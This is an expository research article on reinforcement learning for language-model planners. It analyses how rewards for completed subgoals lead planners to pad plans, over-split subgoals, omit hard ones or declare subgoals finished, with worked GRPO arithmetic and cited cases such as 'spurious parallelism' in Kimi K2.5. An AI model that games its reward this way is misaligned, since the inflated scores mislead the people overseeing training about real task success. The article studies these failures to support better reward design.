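# Padded and over-split plans: how per-step rewards lead language-model planners to add trivial subgoals

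## Planners, subgoals and per-step rewards

A language-model planner is a language model, or part of one, that breaks a task into smaller goals, called subgoals, and leaves the detailed work to another component. Developers train some of these planners by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a rule or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. The simplest score records only whether the whole task succeeded, but some training schemes also reward each completed subgoal. Because the planner writes the list of subgoals, it can increase its total reward by adding items that do nothing for the task. It can also split a useful subgoal into needless pieces, or leave out a hard one that it would probably fail. Few published training runs test for this directly, so much of the argument relies on related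 systems and arithmetic.

### The planning loop

ALFWorld, a standard test environment for planners, is a simulated household that the model explores through text. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an ALFWorld task that reads "clean some cup and put it in cabinet". The task divides naturally into three subgoals, or items of a plan: finding the cup, cleaning it and placing it in the cabinet. The planner writes the subgoals, and the executor, which may be a model or an ordinary program, carries out each one through actions. An action is a single move in the environment, such as opening a drawer, so most subgoals take several. A reasoning step is a passage of written reasoning and changes nothing in the environment. The completion check is the rule, classifier or model that determines whether the executor has achieved a subgoal.

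A single language model can serve as all of these components. In HiPER, the model writes three things at every turn: a decision to keep or switch the current subgoal, the subgoal itself, and the next action. It copies the old subgoal if the decision is to keep it, and otherwise writes a new one. The model therefore builds the plan as it works instead of listing every subgoal at the start.

In *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), after each action the model writes out some reasoning and then an explicit yes-or-no judgement on whether the current subgoal is complete. If the answer is no, the model reflects on what it has tried so far and acts again. If the answer is yes, the system compresses the history of that subgoal into a short record, and the model proposes the next subgoal with the earlier ones in view, partly to avoid repeating them.

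Other systems split the work between models. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator, a common name for a planner that hands its subgoals to other agents. Their orchestrator never acts on the environment directly and can only delegate a subtask or finish. When it delegates, it specifies the instruction, the background information, the tools and the model to use. The executor sends back a summary of the result, any files or references it produced, and any error messages. The orchestrator reads all this before choosing its next action.

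Planners write surplus subgoals even when they aren't rewarded for it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* reports a 2026 audit of an off-the-shelf model, Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion parameters, on 20 small grid-world puzzles for which people had written reference plans. The model averaged 8 subgoals a plan, and 5.3 of them matched nothing in the reference. That figure is probably too high, because a subgoal counted as a match only if it contained at least half of the reference subgoal's content words, so a sound subgoal in different words would count as surplus. Still, a long plan at the end of training is weak evidence that the reward caused the extra subgoals unless someone also measured the plans at the start.

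### Reinforcement learning from groups of rollouts

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. The policy is whatever chooses the next output, here the language model itself. A reward is a number the model receives for what it did, and the return is the sum of rewards over an attempt, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. For a planner, it includes every subgoal, action and observation until the task ends or the system runs out of allowed steps.

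A raw reward is hard to learn from without something to compare it with. Success on a task that the model nearly always solves carries little information, while success on a task that it nearly always fails carries a lot. Group-relative training gets its comparison from other rollouts of the same task. The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it. The model produces a group of answers to one question, 64 of them in that work, and each answer gets a reward. The training code then computes an advantage for each:

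advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds with reward 1 and the other three fail with reward 0. The group mean is 0.25, so the successful rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each failed one is 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives an advantage of 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

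*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small there. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean without dividing, and it also drops a separate normalization by answer length. How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with the standard method on grade-school mathematics, using a one-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two short runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. The average gap between the methods was smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

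Both versions compare a rollout only with the others that the same model produced for the same task. A plan that scores above the average of the others receives a positive advantage, even if it is a bad plan, and the training code does not account for why it scored higher.

### Why designers add per-step rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeded. It is usually the easiest reward to get right, but it has two weaknesses that grow with task length.

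One problem is that the outcome reward often gives no signal. If all the rollouts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, found that 59–64% of the training groups in their preliminary ALFWorld runs were of this kind. This is unsurprising, since a model that solves a task one time in twenty will fail every rollout in a group of eight independent attempts about two times in three. Some of those failed rollouts may get much further than others, but they all receive the same outcome reward.

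The other weakness of GRPO with an outcome reward is that it gives every part of a rollout the same advantage, even when the group has both successes and failures. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this problem, Zhang (2026) puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-repair set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a rollout that long fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

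Planners add a further ambiguity. Diao and colleagues point out that a rollout may fail because the subgoal was bad or because the executor bungled a good one, and the final reward cannot separate the two cases. The Kimi Team's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) makes a similar point about its open model, in which a planner assigns subtasks to copies of other models. Some subagents may have failed even if the final answer is correct, and some may have succeeded even if it is wrong.

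The obvious way to make rewards denser is to add per-step rewards, which are rewards for intermediate units such as subgoals, tool calls or reasoning steps. *DeepSeekMath* includes an early example for reasoning steps. A trained model, called a process reward model, scored each step at its end. The training code normalized these scores across the group of sampled answers and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. On two mathematics benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better with this scheme than with outcome rewards alone, so it is reasonable to want denser rewards. However, the number of scores in each sum depends on how many steps the model writes.

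The two simplest ways to reward subgoals are a count reward, which adds a fixed amount for each completed subgoal, and a completion rate, which divides the number of completed subgoals by the number in the plan. Both require only a completion check and some bookkeeping, but they depend on the list of subgoals. If the planner controls that list, it can raise its reward by adding trivial subgoals.

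A designer can get finer feedback without rewarding subgoals. Peng and colleagues keep the task's own reward but change how training distributes it, with separate advantages for the decision to switch, the choice of subgoal and the action. Their 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks. Diao and colleagues add step-level penalties only, for errors that are clear from the environment, such as a subgoal that names an object absent from the scene or an action repeated with the same result. They keep to such clear cases partly because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Zhu and colleagues deduct from the outcome reward for errors that the model diagnoses in its own rollouts. Their method raised the share of ALFWorld groups with a usable signal to 95%, compared with 41% for GRPO.

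### Who writes, who checks and who is trained

Whether a per-step reward invites longer plans depends on who controls the units that it counts. At one end are subgoals that the learner has no hand in. *SCOPE* (2025) includes a comparison of this sort in a text-based crafting game. A fixed procedure goes through recorded demonstrations and sets each subgoal to the contents of the inventory just after the player crafted an intermediate item. The completion check is a rule: the subgoal is done once the agent holds at least those items. A learner working through such a list cannot lengthen it, whatever the reward. The cost is that someone has to write the procedure, which is feasible in a simple crafting game and may not be in more complex settings. (Subgoals from a language model did nearly as well there, with a success rate only 2% lower.)

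Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator writes its own subtasks, but it learned to do so by imitating expert trajectories. If the experts' plans contained unnecessary subtasks, it could have learned to add them too. However, its training did not reward longer plans more than shorter ones.

In HiPER and HIPIF, the same trained model writes the subgoals, carries them out and judges when to move on. Neither system rewards the model for each completed subgoal. If a developer added such a reward, the model would control both the number of subgoals and whether each one counts as complete, so it could presumably earn the reward by declaring subgoals finished.

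Kimi K2.5 comes closer to the troublesome arrangement, and its developers have published the reward. The orchestrator decides how many subagents to create and what to ask of each. The subagents are frozen: they run from fixed checkpoints and learn nothing during this stage, so training changes only the orchestrator. Its reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subagents that finish) + (quality of the final result)

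The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, which pushes it to explore, because it can otherwise settle into doing everything through a single agent. But this bonus can also lead to what the Kimi Team call "spurious parallelism", a form of reward hacking in which the orchestrator spawns many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. They added the second term to prevent this, and they reduce both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training so that only the final result is rewarded by the end.

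*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a planner called ParaManager with a similar reward, which combines accuracy, format, diversity and efficiency. Part of the diversity term compares the number of calls in a round, which the planner chooses, with a threshold. However, the term is an average of two yes-or-no bonuses, so extra calls can increase the reward only up to a limit.

It is hard to say how common such rewards are in commercial products. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of trained multi-agent systems, Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but in the public material he examined, up to May 2026, Zhang found no disclosure of whether reinforcement learning shaped how those agents divide their work.

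### A running example

A small invented task will serve for the calculations. A user asks for a report that needs four facts. The planner writes the plan, and the executor looks up the facts. The four lookups succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and they are independent, so getting one fact right makes no difference to the chance of getting another right. The task succeeds only if all four are right, which happens with probability

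0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.353

The straightforward plan has four subgoals, one for each fact. A completion check passes or fails each subgoal, and the outcome reward is 1 if the report gets all four facts right and 0 otherwise. Training updates only the planner and keeps the executor frozen, like the subagents in Kimi K2.5.

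## What makes a subgoal redundant or a plan too finely split

Suppose the planner adds a fifth subgoal, "re-read the user's request", to the plan for the four-fact report. The executor completes it every time, but the chance of success stays at 0.353 and the run uses a little more compute. Most people would call that subgoal padding. Other cases are harder and can't be judged by the plan's length, because an extra subgoal sometimes makes success much more likely.

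### The removal test

A subgoal is padding if deleting it neither lowers the chance that the whole task succeeds nor raises the cost of succeeding. One can test this by running the plan many times with and without the subgoal, keeping the executor and the rest of the plan the same. By this test, the re-reading step is padding because deleting it only saves money, but the third lookup is not, because the task never succeeds without it. The definition includes cost because some subgoals save work without making success more likely. For example, finding a single table that contains all four facts might spare the executor several searches.

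This definition is narrow. A subgoal that adds 0.001 to the chance of success and doubles the resources the plan uses does not count as padding, although it is probably not worth including. To count it as padding, someone would have to decide how much a success is worth.

The test also requires many runs. When the success rate is near 0.35, detecting a drop of five percentage points at two standard errors takes about 700 rollouts of each version.

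Testing each subgoal by deleting it alone from the full plan can give the wrong answer when subgoals overlap. Suppose the lookup for the second fact fails 30% of the time, and another source supplies the fact in 70% of those cases. The planner adds two backup subgoals that both consult this other source and always get the same answer. The executor now finds the second fact with probability 0.91, and the task succeeds with probability 0.459. Deleting either backup alone makes no difference, so each looks like padding, but deleting both returns the chance of success to 0.353. The solution is to delete one subgoal and then test the shorter plan, which shows that the remaining backup is necessary.

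Testing subgoals one at a time can miss redundant pairs that cancel each other out. A plan might tell the executor to put a cup in a drawer and later to take it out again. Deleting only the second subgoal leaves the cup in the drawer, and if only the first is deleted, the executor may search an empty drawer for it. Deleting both loses nothing. A thorough test would therefore also try deleting groups of subgoals, but even a plan with ten subgoals has 1,023 possible deletions.

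### Hard cases for the removal test

A verification step produces nothing by itself, and its value depends on what happens after a failed check. Suppose the plan includes a reliable check after each of the two lookups that succeed with probability 0.7, and the executor retries once if the check fails. Each lookup then succeeds with probability 0.91, and the chance of completing the task rises from 0.353 to 0.596. If the executor carries on regardless of the result, the checks are padding. The plan may be worded identically in both cases, so reading it is not enough to tell whether the checks are useful.

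A search that finds nothing can still be a necessary part of a plan. In ALFWorld, the executor may open several empty cabinets before it finds the cup, because the planner didn't know where the cup was. If the cup is equally likely to be in any of four cabinets, a plan that leaves one out will fail a quarter of the time. The removal test should therefore average over many versions of the task, with the cup in different places, instead of replaying one run, where the executor could have skipped every empty cabinet. A second search of a cabinet that the executor has just found empty is padding in every version, unless something could have moved the cup in the meantime.

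Whether a subgoal to write a note is redundant can depend on how much history the executor keeps. A note doesn't change the environment, but it can change what the executor knows later. HIPIF compresses the history of each finished subgoal, so an executor that works this way could lose a detail that wasn't in a note. An executor that keeps the whole history in view might do equally well without the note, in which case the subgoal is padding.

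Safety checks that rarely matter are the easiest to mistake for redundant steps. Suppose a plan backs up a database before a risky change, and the change goes wrong once in 500 runs. About 82% of the time, a set of 100 evaluation rollouts will include no such failure, and the backup will look like padding. Running more rollouts or causing the fault on purpose would help. But no number of rollouts will show the backup's value if a run counts as successful whenever it makes the requested change, even if it destroys other data.

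### Omission

Omission, the opposite fault, means leaving out a subgoal that the task needs. A subgoal has been omitted if adding it to the plan makes success more likely. In the running example, a planner could drop the third fact, which has a lookup probability of only 0.7. The executor would then complete every remaining subgoal 50.4% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the full plan. But the task would never succeed, because the report would always lack that fact.

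Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. In their system, SGA-ACR, one language model proposes three plans, and a second criticizes and ranks them. The second model also flags whether the best plan needs revision, and if it does, a third model revises it. When the researchers removed the flag, so that the third model revised at every planning step, the game score fell from 17.6 to 16.7. They attribute the drop to "over-refinement", meaning needless changes to good plans. These changes can't have split the plans more finely, because every plan in SGA-ACR has exactly three subgoals. The drop is smaller than the spread they report for either score (1.2 and 1.1), so it is weak evidence by itself.

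In one of their two worked cases, the best plan was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe. The third model replaced it with a plan to collect stone, place a furnace and make the pickaxe, which the critic had already rejected because it left out the table the pickaxe requires. In the other case, a table was already in view, and the critic marked "place table" as redundant in one of the proposed plans. Counting subgoals would miss both faults. A fixed list of trivial subgoals would get one of the cases wrong, because whether "place table" is needed depends on the state.

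### The merge test

Over-fragmentation means splitting a useful subgoal into more pieces than the executor benefits from. The removal test can't detect it, because every piece may be necessary. If the planner splits "clean the cup" into carrying the cup to the sink, turning on the tap and rinsing, deleting any piece leaves a dirty cup. In the merge test, the executor attempts adjacent subgoals as one. If it is at least as likely to succeed and uses no more resources, the split was unnecessary.

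Whether splitting a subgoal helps depends largely on whether each piece is checked. Suppose an executor completes one long subgoal with probability 0.7, and the planner can split it into three pieces that each succeed with probability 0.9. The chance that all three succeed is 0.729, hardly better than 0.7. If a reliable check follows each piece and the executor can retry a failed piece once, each piece succeeds with probability 0.99, and the chance that all three succeed rises to 0.970.

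The long subgoal could also have a check and a retry, which would raise its probability of success to 0.91, but a retry would mean repeating the whole job. Not counting the checks, the long version would take 1.3 times the work of a single attempt on average, compared with about 1.1 times for the split version. The split version also needs good checks to be the better choice. If each check misses half of the failures, the three pieces succeed together with probability 0.844.

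Splitting can also hurt a plan, because each handover from one piece to the next can lose information. Suppose the same long subgoal is cut into equal pieces that would together succeed with probability 0.7 without retries. Each piece gets one retry after a reliable check, and each handover ruins the task 1% of the time. The chance of success is 0.910 with one piece, 0.944 with three and 0.902 with ten, so three pieces are best and ten are slightly worse than no split. For a weaker executor, which completes the long subgoal only 30% of the time, the best number is eleven, so even in this simple model the right number of subgoals for a task depends on the executor.

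### Evidence on how finely to split

The most direct test comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*. A harness is the software around an agent that divides its task and guides its work. They derive an upper limit on the chance of success:

P(success) ≤ exp(−Σ [η + (ρ − log M)₊])

The sum runs over the subgoals. η is the loss from crossing from one subgoal to the next, so every extra subgoal adds to it. M is the number of actions the agent may take on a subgoal. ρ is the gap between the progress a subgoal requires and the amounts of progress the agent can reliably make. The subscript plus sign means negative values count as zero. A subgoal can be too large for the agent to reach in M actions, or so small that the agent tends to overshoot it. The formula gives only a ceiling, so it can't show where actual performance peaks.

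They looked for the peak in a simulation where an agent has to reach 100 by adding random amounts, with the total split into 1 to 20 subgoals. The agent gets four moves per subgoal and must land within 2 of each target. Their "Large" agent adds 6 to 14 per move. It can't reach 100 in four moves, so it always fails with a single subgoal. With 20 subgoals of 5 each, it overshoots unless its first move is a 6 or a 7. Agents with smaller moves did best at different numbers of subgoals, which fits the claim that the right split depends on the executor.

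In the same simulation, an agent can pass every check and still fall short of the goal. With ten subgoals of 10 and a tolerance of 4, it can make a single move of 6 for each subgoal and finish at 60 instead of 100. Wang and colleagues found that looser tolerances raised the share of runs that passed every check but could also increase the final error.

A more realistic test used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line. One model wrote plans of one to ten steps for each task, and another model, GLM-5, followed them. The pass rate rose with the number of steps, peaked at six and then fell. This evidence is thin because the curve covers only 32 tasks, with one attempt per task at each plan length. A single task moves the pass rate by about three percentage points, so chance could easily shift the peak. The planner also wrote a new plan for each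 length, so the plans differed in content as well as in how finely they split the task.

In a case study on one of these tasks, an agent completed the task when given only the first three steps of a plan, but when given the full plan, it kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished. Surplus subgoals can therefore make an agent fail as well as waste effort, at least in this one case.

Two other papers give mixed evidence on whether an intermediate level of detail works best. *StructRL* (2026) trained a robot-control model on household tasks and varied how many subtasks earned a reward. When the task was storing leftovers, the sparsest set rewarded only the final result, a moderate one rewarded getting each food into the bowl and the bowl into the fridge, and the densest ones added small checkpoints in the robot's motion. Performance was best at a moderate density and declined when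 the subtasks became too fine. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) varied how much of a cross-border tax task each agent handled. The intermediate split's advantage over the finest one fell short of the threshold set in advance, but the study was a pilot and could have missed a real effect.

The tax study also tested the effect of adding one false record in the correct format. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, most of all in the finely split ones. A format check would have accepted the record, which illustrates how much the benefit of splitting depends on checks that catch the errors that matter.

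The best case for extreme splitting comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every move correctly. It gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.

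Splitting alone wouldn't have achieved this, because a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of making a million unchecked moves without an error. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, requiring the winning answer to lead by k votes reduces the error rate per move to about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, this is about one in a billion, and the whole solution is right about 99.9% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was only roughly true, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

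Fine splitting makes this kind of voting practical. If each call has to produce m moves, two calls agree only if their whole sequences match, and the expected computation grows roughly in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p = 0.99, assigning 100 moves to each call would multiply the computation by about 2.7, and assigning 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000. A plan with a million items can thus pass both tests. No move is padding, because the solution is the shortest possible, and merging moves would require more computation.

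However, Meyerson and colleagues, rather than a planner, decided in advance what counted as a step, and they put the solution strategy in every prompt. They tried to find good splits automatically in some early trials on multiplying large numbers, but left most of that work for the future. Their result therefore supports fine splitting where the pieces are known, similar and easy to check. In the Terminal-Bench test, by contrast, the agent received its steps as a list in the prompt and a verifier judged only the finished task, which may partly explain why longer plans stopped helping.

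All this makes fixed targets for plan size look doubtful. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, scores the complexity of each subtask in a plan and aims for an average between 4 and 7. That range may suit some executors, but *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats the best subtask size as an open question and suggests that it may depend on the size of the model. *EffGen* also measures coverage, the share of the task's requirements that the subtasks address. Measuring coverage helps guard against omissions, but adding a useless subtask never lowers the score. The executor may matter more than the planner in any case, since *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) found that a stronger execution model improved results more than a stronger planning model did.

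### Long plans before any training

None of these studies shows how a planner splits tasks on its own, though the audit in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* gives some idea. The reference plans for its puzzles from MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds, averaged about 3.6 subgoals, while the untrained Qwen model's plans averaged 8. Even so, the model's plans covered only 54.8% of the reference subgoals. The prompt allowed up to 12 subgoals, which may have encouraged long plans.

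The word-overlap rule behind these figures can't establish that the plans combine a lot of padding with a lot of omission. If the reference subgoal is "go to the key" and the model writes three separate movements that lead to the key, the rule may count three surplus subgoals and one missing subgoal, although the plan would work. The paper describes the extra items as wordy, low-level instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall", which sound more like over-fragmentation than padding. The audit can't distinguish over-fragmentation from padding because it did not run the plans with subgoals removed or merged.

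A small follow-up shows that wording can also make a subgoal redundant. The researchers trained a controller to follow the model's plans, with a completion check that looked for phrases such as "unlock the door". The model's wording never matched, so the system never advanced past the first subgoal in three training runs. By the removal test, every later subgoal in that system was padding, however sensible it looked.

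Even with the audit as a baseline, a before-and-after comparison would not show that a particular reward caused a change in the plans. Suppose someone trains this planner with a reward for each completed subgoal, and its plans grow from eight subgoals to nine on the same puzzles. The extra subgoal might have appeared under a different reward too. A better experiment would train a second copy of the planner on the outcome reward alone, for the same number of training steps, and apply the removal and merge tests to both planners' plans.

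## Why paying for completed subgoals produces more and easier ones

Whether changing the plan raises the reward depends on how the reward combines completed subgoals. The four-fact report is a small enough example to work through exactly.

### One task, four plans

The table compares the straightforward plan with three altered versions. The padded plan adds six subgoals that the executor always completes, such as re-reading the user's request. The split plan turns each lookup into three subgoals: open the search tool, find the fact and write it down. Only finding the fact can fail. The last plan omits one of the two lookups that succeed with probability 0.7. The executor attempts every subgoal, even after a failure. The table and the other worked examples in this section use invented numbers, not measurements of trained planners.

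| Plan | Subgoals | Expected number completed | Expected completion rate | Chance that all subgoals complete | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 4 | 3.1 | 0.775 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Six trivial subgoals added | 10 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Each lookup split into three | 12 | 11.1 | 0.925 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| One 0.7 lookup omitted | 3 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.504 | 0 |

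Padding a plan nearly triples a reward that counts completed subgoals, and splitting subgoals raises it even more, although neither makes the report more likely to be right. Leaving out a lookup that succeeds 70% of the time lowers the reward, because the lookup adds 0.7 to the expected count. But if the plan has a maximum length, leaving it out can raise the reward. With room for only four subgoals, replacing the lookup with a trivial subgoal raises the expected count from 3.1 to 3.4, even though the task can no longer succeed.

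The completion rate rises under all three changes. Suppose a plan has n subgoals with an average chance of completion r, and the planner adds one whose chance is p. The new rate is (nr + p) ÷ (n + 1), which is higher than r exactly when p is higher than r. So adding a subgoal that is easier than average raises the rate, as does deleting one that is harder than average.

Padding has diminishing returns. The first trivial subgoal raises the completion rate from 0.775 to 0.82, but the sixth only raises it from 0.90 to 0.91. Deleting subgoals can raise the rate faster, since a plan that consists only of "re-read the user's request" has a completion rate of 1. Training on the completion rate could therefore produce very long plans or very short ones. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports both lengthening and shortening in mathematical reasoning, with two different rewards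 that divided by the number of steps.

### Products and minimums

A designer could instead reward the planner only if every subgoal in the plan passes its check. The expected reward is then the product of the subgoals' chances of completion, which is 0.353 for the straightforward plan. Perfectly reliable padding leaves the product unchanged, and slightly unreliable padding lowers it. Six extra subgoals that each complete 99% of the time would reduce it to 0.332. But omission raises the product to 0.504, because a plan is more likely to pass every check without a subgoal that might fail.

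If each check gives only a pass or a fail, rewarding the minimum score over the subgoals is the same as rewarding the plan only when every subgoal passes. The two differ if the checker gives graded scores. If each score equalled the subgoal's chance of completion, the minimum would be 0.7 for all four plans in the table, and the planner would have to omit both lookups that score 0.7 to raise it to 0.8.

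*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters whether a reasoning step is valued by the sum or the minimum of the rewards that follow it. Reinforcement learning normally uses the sum, so the range of possible values grows with the number of steps. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, ten steps can be worth up to 10 and a hundred steps up to 100, while the minimum stays between 0 and 1.

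In practice, Cheng and colleagues only approximate the minimum. They take a weighted average that gives lower scores much larger weights, and a setting called the temperature controls how much larger. With their temperature of 0.1 and scores equal to the chances in the running example, the straightforward plan gets 0.726 and the padded plan gets 0.755. Padding therefore still raises a plan's score slightly, but far less than it does under a sum.

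None of these formulas can detect omissions, because the planner's list doesn't show what the planner left out. A coverage score like the one in *EffGen* can detect them, but it doesn't penalize padding. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an early version of a critic model that was rewarded for recall, the share of human critiques that its own critiques matched. An extra critique could never lower that share, and the model learned to write too many.

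Normalizing the scores doesn't necessarily prevent padding. Suppose the summed, normalized step scores of *DeepSeekMath* were applied to subgoals, starting with a group of straightforward plans whose pass-or-fail checks have an average score of 0.775 and a standard deviation of about 0.418. A trivial subgoal would add 0.54 to the advantage of everything before it, while a lookup that succeeds 70% of the time would subtract 0.18 on average. Training would therefore encourage trivial subgoals and discourage necessary ones, although the gain from padding would shrink as easy subgoals raised the group average.

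The position of the padding matters if the executor stops at the first failure instead of attempting every subgoal. On the straightforward plan, such an executor completes 2.32 subgoals on average. Adding six trivial subgoals at the start raises this to 8.32, but adding them at the end raises it only to 4.44, because the executor often stops before reaching them. The completion rate rises from 0.58 to 0.83 with the padding at the start and falls to 0.44 with the padding at the end. A planner trained to maximize either the number of completed subgoals or the completion rate would probably learn to begin its plans with easy subgoals.

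### When omission is worth a lost success

Most designers would add an outcome reward, which penalizes an omission according to how much it lowers the chance of success. Suppose the reward is S + λR, where S is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, R is the completion rate and λ is the weight on it. In the running example, omitting a 0.7 lookup raises the expected completion rate by 0.025 and lowers the expected value of S by 0.353. The omission increases the expected reward only if λ is greater than 14, and no sensible designer would set it that high.

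The calculation is very different for a subgoal that is very unlikely to succeed. If the omitted lookup had only a 5% chance of success, the full plan would succeed 2.5% of the time and have a completion rate of 0.61. Omitting the lookup would raise the completion rate to 0.80, which would increase the total reward for any λ above about 0.13. For comparison, one reward that Rahman and colleagues tested gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a model's assessment of the whole solution, which is equivalent to a λ of 0.67.

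This makes the incentive for omission strongest on the hardest tasks, where designers most want partial credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on a single competition problem after its ability to produce the correct answer had been suppressed. With credit for intermediate steps, the model's average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. The model hadn't cheated, since the steps were genuine parts of a solution, but someone who looked only at the reward would have thought that training was going well.

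### The condition for padding

Padding is easier to analyse with a count reward. Suppose the planner receives S + λN, where N is the number of completed subgoals and λ is the payment for each. The planner adds one subgoal that the executor always completes. This increases N by one, costs an amount c if the reward includes a charge for resources, and lowers the chance of success by d. The expected reward changes by

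λ − c − d

so padding pays whenever λ > c + d. If the executor completes the extra subgoal only with probability q, the condition becomes λq > c + d. A useful subgoal has a negative d because it raises the chance of success, so it may be worth adding even if λ is zero.

A surplus subgoal may do very little harm. Suppose the reward includes no penalty for resource use, and each extra handover makes the task fail 1% of the time. In the running example, the first surplus subgoal lowers the chance of success by 0.0035, so padding raises the expected reward when λ is 0.01 but not when it is 0.002. On a task that succeeds only 2% of the time, the loss is just 0.0002, so padding raises the expected reward at both values. A single λ for all tasks is therefore least likely to prevent padding on tasks where the planner usually fails.

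Even in the running example, a λ of 0.002 isn't completely safe. Each surplus subgoal removes 1% of the remaining chance of success, so the loss from each additional one shrinks as the plan gets longer, while the reward for completing it stays the same. Adding one surplus subgoal lowers the total reward, but adding 128 or more raises it above that of the unpadded plan. Training would be unlikely to produce such long plans, because moderately padded plans score worse than unpadded ones.

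The condition also applies to rewards that change with the number of units. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* adds 1 to the reward for solving the task and 0.5 if its planner averages at least 1.25 calls per round. A run of four rounds with one call each could gain 0.5, half the reward for solving the task, by adding one pointless call, though a second would gain nothing more.

The same reward contains a less obvious completion rate in its format term, which is the share of rounds with correctly formatted output. A planner that has made one formatting mistake can therefore raise its score by adding more correctly formatted rounds. The paper's penalties for token and tool use weaken this incentive.

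### Why a small λ may not protect

At λ = 0.01, a failed rollout needs 100 more completed subgoals than a successful one to match its reward, so success will almost always rank above failure. The bonus will only break ties between rollouts with the same outcome, and a designer might therefore conclude that a small λ makes padding harmless.

Under group-relative training, a tie-breaker can become the whole training signal. Suppose four rollouts of the same task all succeed, with 4, 5, 6 and 9 completed subgoals. With a bonus of λ = 0.01 per subgoal, their rewards are 1.04, 1.05, 1.06 and 1.09. The mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.0187, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Reducing λ shrinks the reward differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages are the same for any positive λ.

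The plan with nine subgoals did no better at the task than the others, but its advantage is close to 1.73, which is what a plan would get under an outcome reward if it were the only one of four to succeed. Training then makes the plan with four subgoals less likely, even though it may have been the best one.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this cancellation for a different bonus, which scores the reasoning in answers that agree with the majority. They kept the bonus within 0.05 either way so that it could never reverse the order of agreeing and disagreeing answers. But when all the answers in a group agree, the advantage is

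advantage = (b − group mean of b) ÷ (standard deviation of b + ε/λ)

where b is the bonus before weighting. The constant ε, which is one millionth in their code, prevents division by zero. It is the only reason that λ still matters at all. With the subgoal counts above in place of b, λ would have to fall to about half a millionth before the advantages halved. Gwak and Ritter calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which would make the four advantages −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39, but λ cancels in the same way.

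When every plan in a group succeeds, the planner would learn nothing from an outcome reward alone. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) starts from this problem. Such groups become more common as a planner improves, and with an added reward for the number of completed subgoals, the planner would learn from them only to complete more subgoals.

The same thing happens when every rollout fails, and a completion rate can then reward a plan for leaving out a subgoal. Suppose three rollouts use the full four-fact plan and fail one lookup each, while a fourth leaves out the hardest lookup and completes the other three. The completion rates are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. For any positive λ, normalization gives the fourth rollout an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone success would get. More than half of the groups in Zhu and colleagues' preliminary ALFWorld runs had no variation in success, so this could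 affect a large part of training.

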